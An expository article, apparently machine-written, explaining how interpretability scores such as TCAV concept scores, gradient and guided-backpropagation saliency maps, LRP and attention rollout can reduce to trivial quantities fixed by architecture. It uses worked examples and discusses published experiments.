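# Interpretability metrics that reduce to trivial quantities under common architectures

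## When an interpretability score is fixed in advance

Interpretability research studies what a neural network has learned and how it turns an input into an output. Researchers often compute scores from a network, either single numbers or maps of numbers, and treat them as evidence about it. For some of these scores, the algebra of the architecture determines part or all of the result in advance. Researchers can then calculate the score by hand without running the network, and in the worst cases they need only the layer sizes and the number of examples. An analytic reduction is a proof that, under stated conditions, a score equals or approaches a simpler quantity than the one its users want to measure.

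Doctors, auditors and regulators who consult a score want evidence about a particular network or case, and a result that would have been the same for another gives them none. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran a software library's version of one such score on networks that detect skin cancer. They found that 95.8% of the results were exactly 0 or 1, although the score is a share of images and can in principle fall anywhere in between.

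### Layers, weights and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes another list, its activations, which become the input of the next layer. The number of activations is the layer's width. The main operation inside a layer is an affine map, which multiplies the input a by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b to give Wa + b. Training adjusts the entries of W (the weights) and b (the biases) until the network's outputs fit the training examples. We use "weights" for both when the difference does not matter.

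The network applies a simple non-linear function between the affine maps. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Without this function, a hundred layers could compute no more than one, since an affine map of an affine map is also affine. A classifier produces one raw number for each class, called a logit, and a final formula turns the logits into probabilities.

The gradient of a logit is a list of slopes that show how fast the logit rises or falls as each input number grows. Analysts can also take the gradient with respect to the activations of a middle layer. The slopes of a curved function change with the input, but an affine map has the same slopes everywhere, because raising its first input by one unit always adds the first weight to the output. Several of the reductions in this field follow from these constant slopes.

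### Attributions, concept scores and probes

An attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the attribution is usually shown as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from explanation, a wider category that also includes examples, counterfactuals and rules. They argue that an attribution has a meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it. In one of their examples, the function is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ and the input is (1, 1). Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input (the baseline) to the actual one, gives each feature ½ when the baseline is (0, 0). When the baseline is (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second feature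 1. Both answers are valid because they compare the same prediction with different baselines.

Concept scores use human concepts instead of pixels. An analyst collects pictures of a concept such as stripes, finds a direction in a layer's activations that separates them from other pictures, and checks whether moving an image's activations along that direction raises the logit for "zebra". The best-known version, the TCAV score (testing with concept activation vectors), is the share of zebra images for which the logit rises.

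A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this confusion under one of four ways interpretability goes wrong, a mismatch between what researchers measured and what their claim is about. Analytic reductions are the cases where algebra can prove the mismatch.

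### The linear model

The simplest reduction occurs in a model with no hidden layers. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with f(x) = w·x, where x lists income, debt and years at the current address in suitable units, and w = (2, −1, 0.5). The slope of f with respect to the i-th feature is wᵢ, so the gradient map is w for every applicant.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | (1, 3, 4) | (5, 1, 2) |
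| Output f(x) | 1 | 10 |
| Gradient map | (2, −1, 0.5) | (2, −1, 0.5) |
| Gradient times input | (2, −3, 2) | (10, −1, 1) |

Applicant A has a low score, and debt had the largest effect on it, subtracting 3 points. The gradient map still ranks income first, as it does for B and every other applicant. The map correctly shows how sensitive the model is to each feature, but it doesn't explain A's score because it uses no information about A.

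*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) works through the linear case for two further methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, and since the gradient is w for every copy, the average is also w. For integrated gradients, the gradient is constant along the path from the baseline x̄ to the input x, so the method returns (x − x̄) multiplied entry by entry with w. With a baseline of zero, this is the last row of the table. The integral also reduces to one multiplication, but unlike w, the result differs between A and B.

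*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) warns that a saliency map is only a local explanation, which may look very different if a single pixel moves, and contrasts it with linear models, which describe global relationships. On a linear model, however, the gradient map is the same for every input, so it is a global description even though it is presented as a local one.

Whether the gradient is the same for every applicant depends on which output is differentiated. If the bank first converts f into a probability p with the usual logistic formula, the gradient becomes p(1 − p)w, and the factor p(1 − p) varies by applicant. It is about 0.2 for A and 0.00005 for B. The proportions between the features don't change, however, so the two maps look identical after they are rescaled to a common range, as saliency maps usually are.

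### What the score no longer depends on

Calling a score "trivial" is vague, so it helps to ask what the score is insensitive to. Adebayo and colleagues use the term invariances for transformations of the data or the model that do not change a method's output. An invariance that conflicts with the task is a reason to reject the method for that task, though the method may still work well for another.

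The gradient of a linear model is the same for every input. ReLU networks come close to this, because they are affine within each of many regions of their input space. For example, f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 1) + 5 has slope 0 for every x below ½ and slope 6 for every x above it, so the inputs 0.6 and 100 receive the same gradient although the outputs are 5.6 and 602. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call this property weak dependence on the input and consider it desirable in a measure of local sensitivity. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that concept scores do not depend on the input at all when only an affine map lies between the chosen layer and the logit.

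Some interpretability scores depend on only some of a network's weights. Replacing the final 5 with 5,000 in the same small network changes every output enormously but changes no gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret attribute the problem to the number of parameters. A linear model with D inputs has D weights and one constant, and a map with D entries cannot hold D + 1 numbers. Leaving out the constant seems harmless in a linear model, but a deep network has a bias for every neuron, and these biases do not combine into one constant. Other methods leave out much more. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that the maps from a family of popular attribution methods hardly depend on a network's later layers, which turn general visual features into a decision for one class.

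An edge detector is a classical image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, using no network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output strikingly resembles saliency maps from a trained classifier. An edge map looks specific because it varies from picture to picture, but it contains no information about the model. The gradient of a linear model has the reverse defect, since it consists of the model's weights and is the same for every picture. Mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, is a less obvious case. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), the true mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is constant or infinite in a network without internal randomness, so it cannot track the effects of training. Yet researchers had published estimates that changed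 during training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that those estimates were instead measuring how tightly the activations cluster.

Researchers often use a similarity score between two tables of activations to judge whether two networks represent the same examples in a similar way. Some of these scores stay the same under any invertible linear transformation of the activations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that such a score cannot distinguish two layers that are each at least as wide as the number of examples, provided that no example's activations are a linear combination of the others'. Both layers get the same score when compared with any third layer, whatever the layers have learned.

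Sizes, such as the number of examples, can also fix part of a score. One similarity score finds the k nearest neighbours of each example in both representations and measures the fraction they share. If the representations are unrelated, each of the other n − 1 examples is equally likely to be a neighbour, so the expected score is k/(n − 1). Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) derive this formula in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. With ten neighbours and 101 examples, the score expected by chance is 0.1. Attributions have fixed parts too. Gradient times input is zero wherever a pixel is zero, whatever the weights. This is one reason Adebayo and colleagues could still recognise handwritten digits, which have a black background, in maps from networks trained on random labels.

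A score that reduces to a few weights can still be informative, because the weights are learned in training. In the loan example, w is the entire model, so a regulator can tell from it whether the bank penalises debt. But the score is no longer specific to applicant A. Aslam and colleagues still find a use for the reduced concept score, as a fast substitute for slower ones. A score that reduces to sizes isn't informative in this way, because it contains nothing the model learned.

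### Identities, limits and empirical findings

The evidence against a score also varies in strength. An exact identity holds for every input and every setting of the weights that meets its conditions. For example, the gradient of a linear model with respect to its input always equals the weight vector w. An analyst who accepts the derivation only has to check whether the network meets the conditions.

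A score that becomes trivial only in the limit of many layers is a weaker case, because a real network has a finite number of them. One example is attention rollout, a method for transformers (the architecture behind current language models). Transformers process text as tokens, roughly words, and each layer mixes information between tokens in proportions that add up to one. Rollout multiplies the layers' tables of proportions together to estimate how much each original token feeds into each final position. Suppose there are two tokens, and every layer keeps 80% of each and takes 20% from the other. The two rows of the product, one for each final position, then differ by 0.6 to the power of the number of layers, which is 0.22 after three layers and 0.002 after twelve. The score still distinguishes the two positions after three layers but barely does after twelve, although the rows never become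 exactly equal.

The result therefore depends on how fast the differences between rows shrink with depth, which theory does not always determine. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, note that the general bound on such products does not by itself guarantee any shrinkage, so they measure it in trained models. They add that the row to which all positions converge need not be uniform and depends on the attention values. But near-identical rows are not evidence of learning, because multiplication alone can produce them.

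Experiments have cast doubt on other scores, though no derivation shows that these are fixed in advance. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examined sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. It compared autoencoders trained on ordinary language models with autoencoders trained on copies with random weights, which served as a null model without the learned structure. In many settings the standard quality scores were similar. No theorem requires this, and on the smallest models the random copies scored noticeably lower, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses about the cause but do not choose between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a smaller example, in which a probe on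 a language model with random weights predicts the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. Such results show that a good score is weak evidence of learning in the models tested, but they do not identify the simpler quantity behind the score or predict how it will behave on other architectures.

A comparison with random weights cannot replace the algebra either. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the gradient map of a linear model passes their randomisation test. It should pass, because the test checks whether the map depends on the weights, and replacing w with random numbers turns the map into noise. Discovering that applicants A and B receive the same map requires doing the derivation or comparing the maps of two applicants.

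## Concept scores computed just before a linear output layer

Almost every neural classifier ends with an affine map from a layer of activations to the logits. Each logit is therefore a linear function of those activations, with one row of weights as its slopes. A TCAV score is the fraction of images for which the logit's slope in the concept's direction is positive. At this layer that slope is the same for every image, so the score is the same for any set of images and can only be 0 or 1.

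### How TCAV works

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV to let people without machine learning expertise test a trained network for concepts they choose. The procedure below uses the concept "striped", the class "zebra" and one layer of the network as an example.

1. The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the activations at the chosen layer. In a convolutional network these form a grid of positions with many numbers at each, which the analyst flattens into one long vector.
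2. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v_C is perpendicular to its boundary and points towards the striped side.
3. For each zebra photo x, the analyst computes the sensitivity S(x) = ∇h_k(a(x)) · v_C. Here a(x) stands for the photo's activations and h_k for the rest of the network, from the chosen layer to the logit of class k. S(x) is the rate at which the zebra logit rises as the activations move along v_C.
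4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S(x) is positive. Only the sign counts, though Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitude instead.

A linear classifier will return a boundary even for two sets of random pictures, so a concept vector can be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and run a two-sided t-test of the scores against 0.5. They reason that a meaningful concept should give consistent scores across runs. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, the test ruled out "dotted", which had scored high for zebras.

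"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also tested TCAV in a case where the right answer was roughly known. It trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, varying the share of wrong captions, and measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions. A network that stays accurate must have relied on the image. The TCAV scores for image and caption followed this measure closely. Fifty people who saw saliency maps for such networks correctly picked whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence for the method, but it doesn't carry over to every layer.

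### The proof and a small example

Suppose that everything after the chosen layer is affine, so that h_k(a) = w_k · a + b_k. The gradient of h_k is then w_k at every point, so S(x) = w_k · v_C for every input x. Because this value is the same for all the zebra photos, the score is 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Aslam and colleagues state this as a theorem.

For example, suppose a layer has three activations, a zebra row w = (3, −1, 2) and a bias of zero. The striped pictures have mean activations (2, 3, 2) and the random pictures (1, 1, 2). The simplest concept vector is the difference between these means, v = (1, 2, 0), so w · v = 3 − 2 + 0 = 1.

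| | Zebra photo 1 | Zebra photo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations a | (4, 0, 1) | (0, 5, 2) |
| Zebra logit | 14 | −1 |
| Zebra logit after a step of 0.1v | 14.1 | −0.9 |

The two photos share only their label, but the logit rises by 0.1 for both, so the TCAV score is 1. If another draw of random pictures has the mean (1.5, 1, 2), the concept vector becomes (0.5, 2, 0) and its product with w is −0.5. The logit now falls for every zebra photo, so the score drops to 0.

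One ReLU is enough to make the score depend on the photos again. If the logit is 3·ReLU(a₁ − 1) − a₂ + 2a₃ and v is again (1, 2, 0), photo 1 has slopes (3, −1, 2) and a sensitivity of 1. In photo 2 the ReLU is off, so the slopes are (0, −1, 2) and the sensitivity is −2, which makes the score ½.

When the concept vector is a difference of means, the affine case simplifies further, because w · v is the mean zebra logit of the striped pictures minus that of the random ones, or 7 − 6 = 1 in the example. The score therefore depends only on which set has the higher average logit, which can be found without computing a gradient.

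### Layers that feed average pooling

The identity also holds one step further back in many image classifiers. ResNet-50 and Inception v3, two widely used ones, end with a convolutional block, an average over all grid positions and a linear classifier. Averaging is linear, so the two final steps together are still affine. With P positions and activations a_p at position p, the logit is

h_k = w_k · (1/P) Σ a_p + b_k.

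With average pooling before the linear classifier, the logit for class k has slope w_k/P at each of the P positions. If v_p is the part of the concept vector at position p, the sensitivity is (1/P) Σ w_k · v_p, or w_k times the average of the v_p, which also doesn't depend on the input. Inception v3 applies dropout, which switches off random activations, between the pooling and the classifier, but only during training.

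DenseNet-121, a third common design, has a normalisation step and a ReLU before the pooling, so the argument fails one layer earlier. The standard classification head of the text model RoBERTa contains a non-linear function, so Aslam and colleagues moved their measurement to after that function, where the theorem holds.

Kim and colleagues plotted scores for GoogLeNet up to a layer labelled "logit", and wrote that scores for layers near it represent more direct influence on the prediction. By their definition, a score computed on the logits is the most extreme case of the identity. The zebra logit has slope 1 with respect to itself and 0 with respect to the others, so the score depends only on the concept vector's zebra entry. A bar of intermediate height can therefore only be an average over repeated runs.

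### Neckties and blond hair

Aslam and colleagues trained networks to tell blond from non-blond people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos with labelled attributes. They tested the concept "necktie". In CelebA, 99.35% of blond people wear no necktie, so a network could learn to use neckties as a shortcut for predicting hair colour. For each layer, they computed 30 concept vectors with a support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundary according to the examples nearest to it, and 30 with SignalCAV, which for two groups reduces to the difference between their means.

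With SignalCAV, the necktie score for the non-blond class was 1.000 ± 0.000 in every layer listed for the three image networks. The SVM scores varied, and their standard deviations show where the affine identity applies. If m out of n scores are 1 and the rest are 0, the mean is m/n and the standard deviation is √(m(n − m)/(n(n − 1))). With n = 30, this gives 0.967 ± 0.183 for m = 29 and 0.533 ± 0.507 for m = 16. Both pairs match the published results to three decimal places.

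| Layer | What lies between it and the logits | SVM score, mean ± SD | SD if all scores were 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer4.2 | pooling, linear classifier | 0.967 ± 0.183 | 0.183 |
| Inception v3, Mixed_7c | pooling, linear classifier | 0.533 ± 0.507 | 0.507 |
| ResNet-50, layer4.0 | two more blocks, then the same | 0.960 ± 0.136 | 0.199 |
| Inception v3, Mixed_7b | one more block, then the same | 0.875 ± 0.186 | 0.336 |
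| DenseNet-121, denselayer16 | normalisation, ReLU, pooling, linear classifier | 0.452 ± 0.340 | 0.506 |

For a given mean, thirty numbers between 0 and 1 have the largest possible standard deviation when each is 0 or 1. The first two rows reach that maximum, so they can contain practically no intermediate scores. The other three rows fall well short of it, so some of their scores must have been fractions.

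The score of 0.533 is therefore the share of concept vectors, sixteen out of thirty, for which neckties push the network towards "non-blond" in every photo. For the other fourteen, neckties do so in none. The score reflects disagreement among the concept vectors and does not depend on the photos, although TCAV's definition would suggest that neckties have this effect in about half of them.

At the pooled layer, a SignalCAV score of 1 means only that photos with neckties have a higher average non-blond logit than photos without. A network that used only hair would get the same score, as long as people wearing neckties were less often blond. This is a reason to be cautious about the scores of 1.000 too, from which Aslam and colleagues infer that the network lowers the non-blond score when a necktie is absent and that both methods found the right concept direction.

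Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced this kind of error in *Explaining Explainability*. They generated images of coloured shapes in which only triangles could be red, and trained a network to recognise striped triangles. "Red" received a high TCAV score, although the label depended only on stripes and shape. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, whatever their colour. The concept vector for red also encoded triangles.

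### What the significance test can detect

The t-test divides the distance between the mean score and 0.5 by a measure of the scores' spread. At an affine layer, a stable concept vector gives the same score, either 0 or 1, in every run, so the spread is zero and the p-value is as small as it can be. The result would be the same with any number of zebra photos, or with random noise in their place.

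A stable score does not require a trained classifier either. If we replace the zebra row w_k with a row of random numbers, r, the product r · v_C is almost never exactly zero. If the 30 concept vectors point in nearly the same direction, the product has the same sign for nearly all of them. Nearly all the scores are then 1, or nearly all are 0, and either result differs significantly from 0.5.

How often this happens depends on how similar the concept vectors are. With 30 scores of 0 or 1, the test passes at the 5% level when at least 21 of them agree, so Mixed_7c, with 16 against 14, failed. If the entries of r are independent and normally distributed, and the concept vectors have equal length and the same cosine similarity to one another, then about 96% of random rows pass at a similarity of 0.99, and about 65% pass at 0.5. The rate falls to about 4%, close to the test's intended error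 rate, only when the vectors are unrelated. The test can therefore detect meaningless concept vectors, as Kim and colleagues intended, but not a meaningless classifier.

Nicolson and colleagues use a different reference value, the mean score of concept vectors trained on random pictures. This doesn't solve the problem, because at an affine layer those vectors give a mixture of zeros and ones, and a stable concept is still distinguishable from that mixture whether the weight row is trained or random.

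Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variances of a concept vector and of each sensitivity fall as 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. They confirmed the rate on image, tabular and text data, and on models that combine images with text. With enough random pictures, therefore, any concept whose average activations differ at all from theirs will pass for nearly any row of weights.

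In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling after a while, although the concept vector kept getting more precise. They attribute this to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is so close to zero that tiny changes in the concept vector flip the sign of the sensitivity. In an ordinary layer, only some inputs are borderline. At an affine layer, all inputs have the same sensitivity, so either all of them are borderline or none are. If all are, the score jumps between 0 and 1 from run to run. The Inception result looks like this case, since its variance is almost the largest that thirty scores can have.

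Aslam and colleagues describe SignalCAV as statistically superior to the SVM because its scores had lower standard deviations and, in most of their comparisons, lower p-values. These results show that a difference of means is a steadier estimate than an SVM boundary. At the penultimate layer, that steadiness alone produces the low p-values.

### The collapse as a shortcut

Aslam and colleagues use their theorem to speed up TCAV and do not present it as an objection. If the score at the penultimate layer is the sign of one dot product, it can be computed without running the network on the evaluation photos or computing their gradients. Their method uses this score as a stand-in for scores up to five layers back, which cut the running time by between 12.5% and 31.9%, depending on the network and layer. The saving is limited because finding the concept vector still takes time.

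The stand-in's quality depends on how well it agrees with the scores it replaces. The paper measures agreement as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two layers' scores, and reports that it is mostly above 0.75 within four layers of the penultimate one. If the penultimate score were a fair coin flip between 0 and 1, the expected agreement would be ½(1 − t) + ½t = ½ for any earlier score t. An agreement of 0.75 is therefore halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

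Part of the agreement between the two layers is also mathematically guaranteed. With SignalCAV, averaging the last block's concept vector over all positions gives the pooled layer's concept vector, so the two layers must have the same score if the same pictures are used for both. For ResNet-50 and Inception v3, six of the eight published values for this pair of layers are 1.000. The other two, 0.955 and 0.963, come from a dataset of synthetic shapes, and different random draws at the two layers would be enough to explain them.

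Only the comparisons at earlier layers are informative, and their results are mixed. On the hair and gender tasks, ResNet-50 reached 1.000 in all five layers. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in a thousand classes, its agreement with SignalCAV fell to 0.662 one block further back and to 0.352 two blocks before that. The SVM scored higher at the same layers, with 0.932 and 0.540, and Aslam and colleagues recommend it for such cases. DenseNet-121 scored 0.200, worse than chance, on the hair and gender tasks at the layer just before its final normalisation and ReLU.

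Like the weights of the loan model, the sign of w_k · v_C still reflects what the network learned, and the product exactly describes the effect of moving along v_C. Reporting it as a dot product of two vectors is accurate, but reporting a "share of zebra images" is misleading because it suggests that the result could vary from image to image.

### Scores that escape the identity

An analyst can differentiate the probability instead of the logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities p_j, so the sensitivity for class k becomes p_k(w_k · v − Σ p_j w_j · v), which does vary with the input. For example, if the products w_j · v are 1 for zebra, 2 for horse and −1 for car, a photo with respective probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 has a weighted average of 1.05. This exceeds zebra's product of 1, so the zebra sensitivity is negative. If the horse and car probabilities were swapped, the average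 would be 0.75 and the sensitivity would be positive.

Using probabilities only partly avoids this problem. Sensitivity is always positive for the class with the largest product and always negative for the class with the smallest. A two-class model, such as a hair-colour or melanoma classifier, has no other classes, so its scores are still 0 or 1.

Another way to avoid this problem is to use the size of each image's sensitivity as well as its sign. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces each image's vote of 0 or 1 with Φ(αS), where S is the image's sensitivity to the concept, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply it rises. An image with a sensitivity near zero then counts as about ½. One choice of α reproduces the average of repeated TCAV runs with no more variance. Another divides S by its standard error, so that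 each vote becomes the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed noise and a flat prior.

They advise spending the whole sampling budget on a single concept vector. Wenkmann and Garreau had recommended splitting it over several smaller runs and averaging the scores. The argument against splitting is that each vector is then computed from fewer pictures and is noisier, which moves the average score closer to ½.

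At an affine layer, the smooth score is no longer 0 or 1, but it is still the same for every image. When the concept vector is a difference of means, the score can be worked out explicitly. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept Activation Vectors* that the covariance of such a vector is Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂, where Σᵢ is the covariance of the activations in set i and nᵢ is the number of images in that set. Multiplying by w_k on both sides replaces each Σᵢ with the variance of the class logit in set i. The standardised sensitivity is then the textbook statistic for comparing the mean class logits of the two sets.

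Suppose the example uses 50 striped and 50 random pictures, and the zebra logits in each set have a standard deviation of 4. The standard error is √(16/50 + 16/50) = 0.8, the statistic is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and every zebra photo receives the score Φ(1.25) = 0.89. This score is a sensible measure of confidence that striped pictures have higher zebra logits than random ones, but a random row of weights can produce high confidence in the same way. This case does not arise in the experiments in *α-TCAV* because they use a non-linear classifier on top of the network's features.

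Computing the score at an earlier layer lets it depend on the inputs but doesn't guarantee a better answer. *Cause and Effect* (2021) tested AlexNet, an older image classifier, at its fifth layer, which is followed by non-linear layers. The concept was the caption "cat" and the class was "dog", a pair that the training data made inconsistent by design. The sensitivities were still positive for every sample, so the score was 1, which was wrong even though no mathematical identity forced it.

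Scores from different layers can also contradict each other, so Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing concept vectors at several layers. They tested whether a ruler in the picture affects the prediction of a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma. The scores indicated a positive influence at layer 3.4 and a negative one at layer 4.2. The concept classifiers were about equally accurate at both layers, so Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion. The algebra gives a reason to treat the two results differently. Layer 4.2 feeds the average pooling, so its score is the share of 30 concept vectors that have a positive product with the classifier's weights, which can be computed without evaluating any melanoma pictures.

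## Saliency maps that ignore the later layers

A concept score computed just before the logits depends on the classifier's weights but not on the input image. Some widely used saliency maps instead follow the image closely but barely change when the network's later layers change or when the analyst chooses a different class. The methods that produce these maps modify the ordinary gradient, whose own maps tend to be noisy in deep networks.

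### Changes to the backward pass

Software computes the gradient of a logit layer by layer, from the output back to the pixels. At an affine layer, this backward pass multiplies the incoming signal by the layer's weights. At a ReLU, it passes the signal on if the ReLU's input was positive for the given picture, and otherwise replaces the signal with zero.

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation differ from ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLUs. Deconvolution passes the signal back through a ReLU whenever the signal is positive, whether or not the ReLU was active in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also requires the ReLU to have been active.

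| ReLU and incoming signal | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Active, −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive, 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Inactive, −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) changes the affine layers instead. It treats the logit as an amount of "relevance", divides it among the neurons of the layer below, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels. There are several rules for dividing the relevance. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, whose contributions (activation times weight) are 3 and −2, for a total of 1.

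| Rule | Share of the first input | Share of the second input |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-z, also called LRP-0 | 3 | −2 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| LRP-αβ with α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 |
| LRP-αβ with α = 1, β = 0 (the z⁺ rule) | 1 | 0 |

LRP-z divides the relevance in proportion to the contributions. LRP-γ first multiplies the positive contributions by 1 + γ. LRP-αβ divides the positive and negative contributions separately, then weights the two groups by α and −β, where α − β = 1. The shares add up to one, so the total relevance is the same at each layer. Deep Taylor decomposition, a related method, uses the z⁺ rule at every layer that follows a ReLU. In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-z gives exactly the gradient times the input.

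### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues began systematically testing saliency maps in 2018. They first replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared each method's maps before and after. They randomised the weights block by block from the logits down, which took 17 steps in Inception v3, and also randomised individual layers separately. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new pictures. If a method produces similar maps for this network and for one trained on the correct labels, its maps cannot show how pictures relate to their correct labels.

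The gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM builds a coarse map from the activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the GradCAM map. Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. The rank correlation between their signed maps before and after randomization dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several more blocks were randomized, because both methods multiply by the input image.

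The methods that failed also produced the maps that looked most like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to convolution, using a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the picture, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The filter covers each pixel in nine positions, and the pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights applied to it at the positions where the ReLU is active. In a region of uniform brightness, the ReLU is active at all nine positions or at none, so the gradient is either the sum of all nine weights or zero. Near an edge, the ReLU is active at only some of the positions, so the gradient takes other values and the map shows outlines even if the filter is random.

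In one of their examples, a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps whether the network was trained or completely random. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed a bug in the guided backpropagation code that kept maps identical even when early layers changed, so the bone-age result needs some caution. In their own runs, the maps stayed the same when only the last layer was random. The main finding about later layers still holds, but the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the whole network does not.

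### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) derived what guided backpropagation computes in a random network. A small example is a network whose hidden layer contains each of the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) twice, once with an output weight of +1 and once with −1. Its input is a patch of two pixels, y = (1, 0). The two copies of each filter cancel, so the network's output and gradient are zero for every patch.

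Guided backpropagation keeps only the units that are active and have a positive output weight. For this patch, these are one copy of (1, 1) and one of (1, −1). They add up to (2, 0), which is twice the patch, although the network computes nothing. Deconvolution also keeps the inactive units with positive output weights, and the four filters add up to zero.

The theorem covers a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, all with random, normally distributed weights. A filter is active when its dot product with the image patch is positive. Averaging many active filters cancels every component except the one along the patch, so the guided backpropagation map approaches the input image, up to scaling, as the number of filters grows, whichever class the analyst chooses. In the plain gradient, that component also cancels because positive and negative output weights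 are equally likely, leaving only noise.

The recovery works well in convolutional networks because each filter covers only a few pixels. For a 3 × 3 patch in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, every unit takes the whole picture as input, and 70,000 hidden units still gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters. Deconvolution produced noise in the simplest random network but recovered the picture once the network included max-pooling. Max-pooling keeps the largest activation in each small region, so it mostly selects active units, a restriction that deconvolution itself omits.

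After training, the map recovers only part of the image. In the image classifier VGG-16, the first filters respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map. Later convolutional layers remove more of the background. The map therefore reflects what the trained convolutional filters respond to, but hardly how the network chooses between classes. Randomising only the fully connected layers barely changed the map. Nie and colleagues also altered a photo of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation and deconvolution maps stayed almost the same.

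### Why non-negative products lose the class

LRP has no extra ReLU in its backward pass, so Sixt and colleagues used the signs of its matrices to explain why it ignores the later layers. At each layer, LRP multiplies the relevance by a matrix Z whose entries are the shares from the division rule. The final map is Z₁Z₂…Zₙv, where Z₁ is the matrix nearest the pixels and v selects a class. Under the z⁺ rule, all entries of these matrices are zero or positive.

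Suppose there are two pixels and two classes, and all five layers use the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The first column of the product of the five matrices is the map for class one, and the second column is the map for class two. Dividing each layer's matrix by 3 would make the shares add up to one without changing the maps' directions.

| Matrices multiplied | Map for class one | Map for class two | Cosine similarity |
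|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |
| 5 | (122, 121) | (121, 122) | 0.99997 |

After one layer, the first pixel receives two thirds of the relevance for class one and one third for class two. After five layers, it receives 50.2% and 49.8%, a difference too small to see in a heat map.

In the limit, all columns are multiples of a single vector c, and the product is a rank-one matrix, cγᵀ. Multiplying it by any vector v gives (γ · v)c. The later layers and the class can then affect only the number γ · v, and rescaling the map removes all of that number except its sign. For instance, if a randomised last layer sends back (−1, 0.2), the five matrices turn it into (−97.8, −96.6), which is nearly the same map with its sign reversed. Sixt and colleagues saw such reversals in practice and allowed for them when they compared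 maps. The vector c still depends on the picture and the early layers, because the activations enter the matrices, so the maps look specific to each picture.

The example repeats one matrix, whereas the layers of a real network differ. With non-negative matrices, however, each new column is a sum of the old columns with non-negative weights, so it lies between them and the widest angle between columns can never grow. Negative entries remove this guarantee. The matrix [[2, −1], [1, 2]] rotates vectors as well as stretching them, and after five multiplications its columns are (−38, 41) and (−41, −38), still at right angles.

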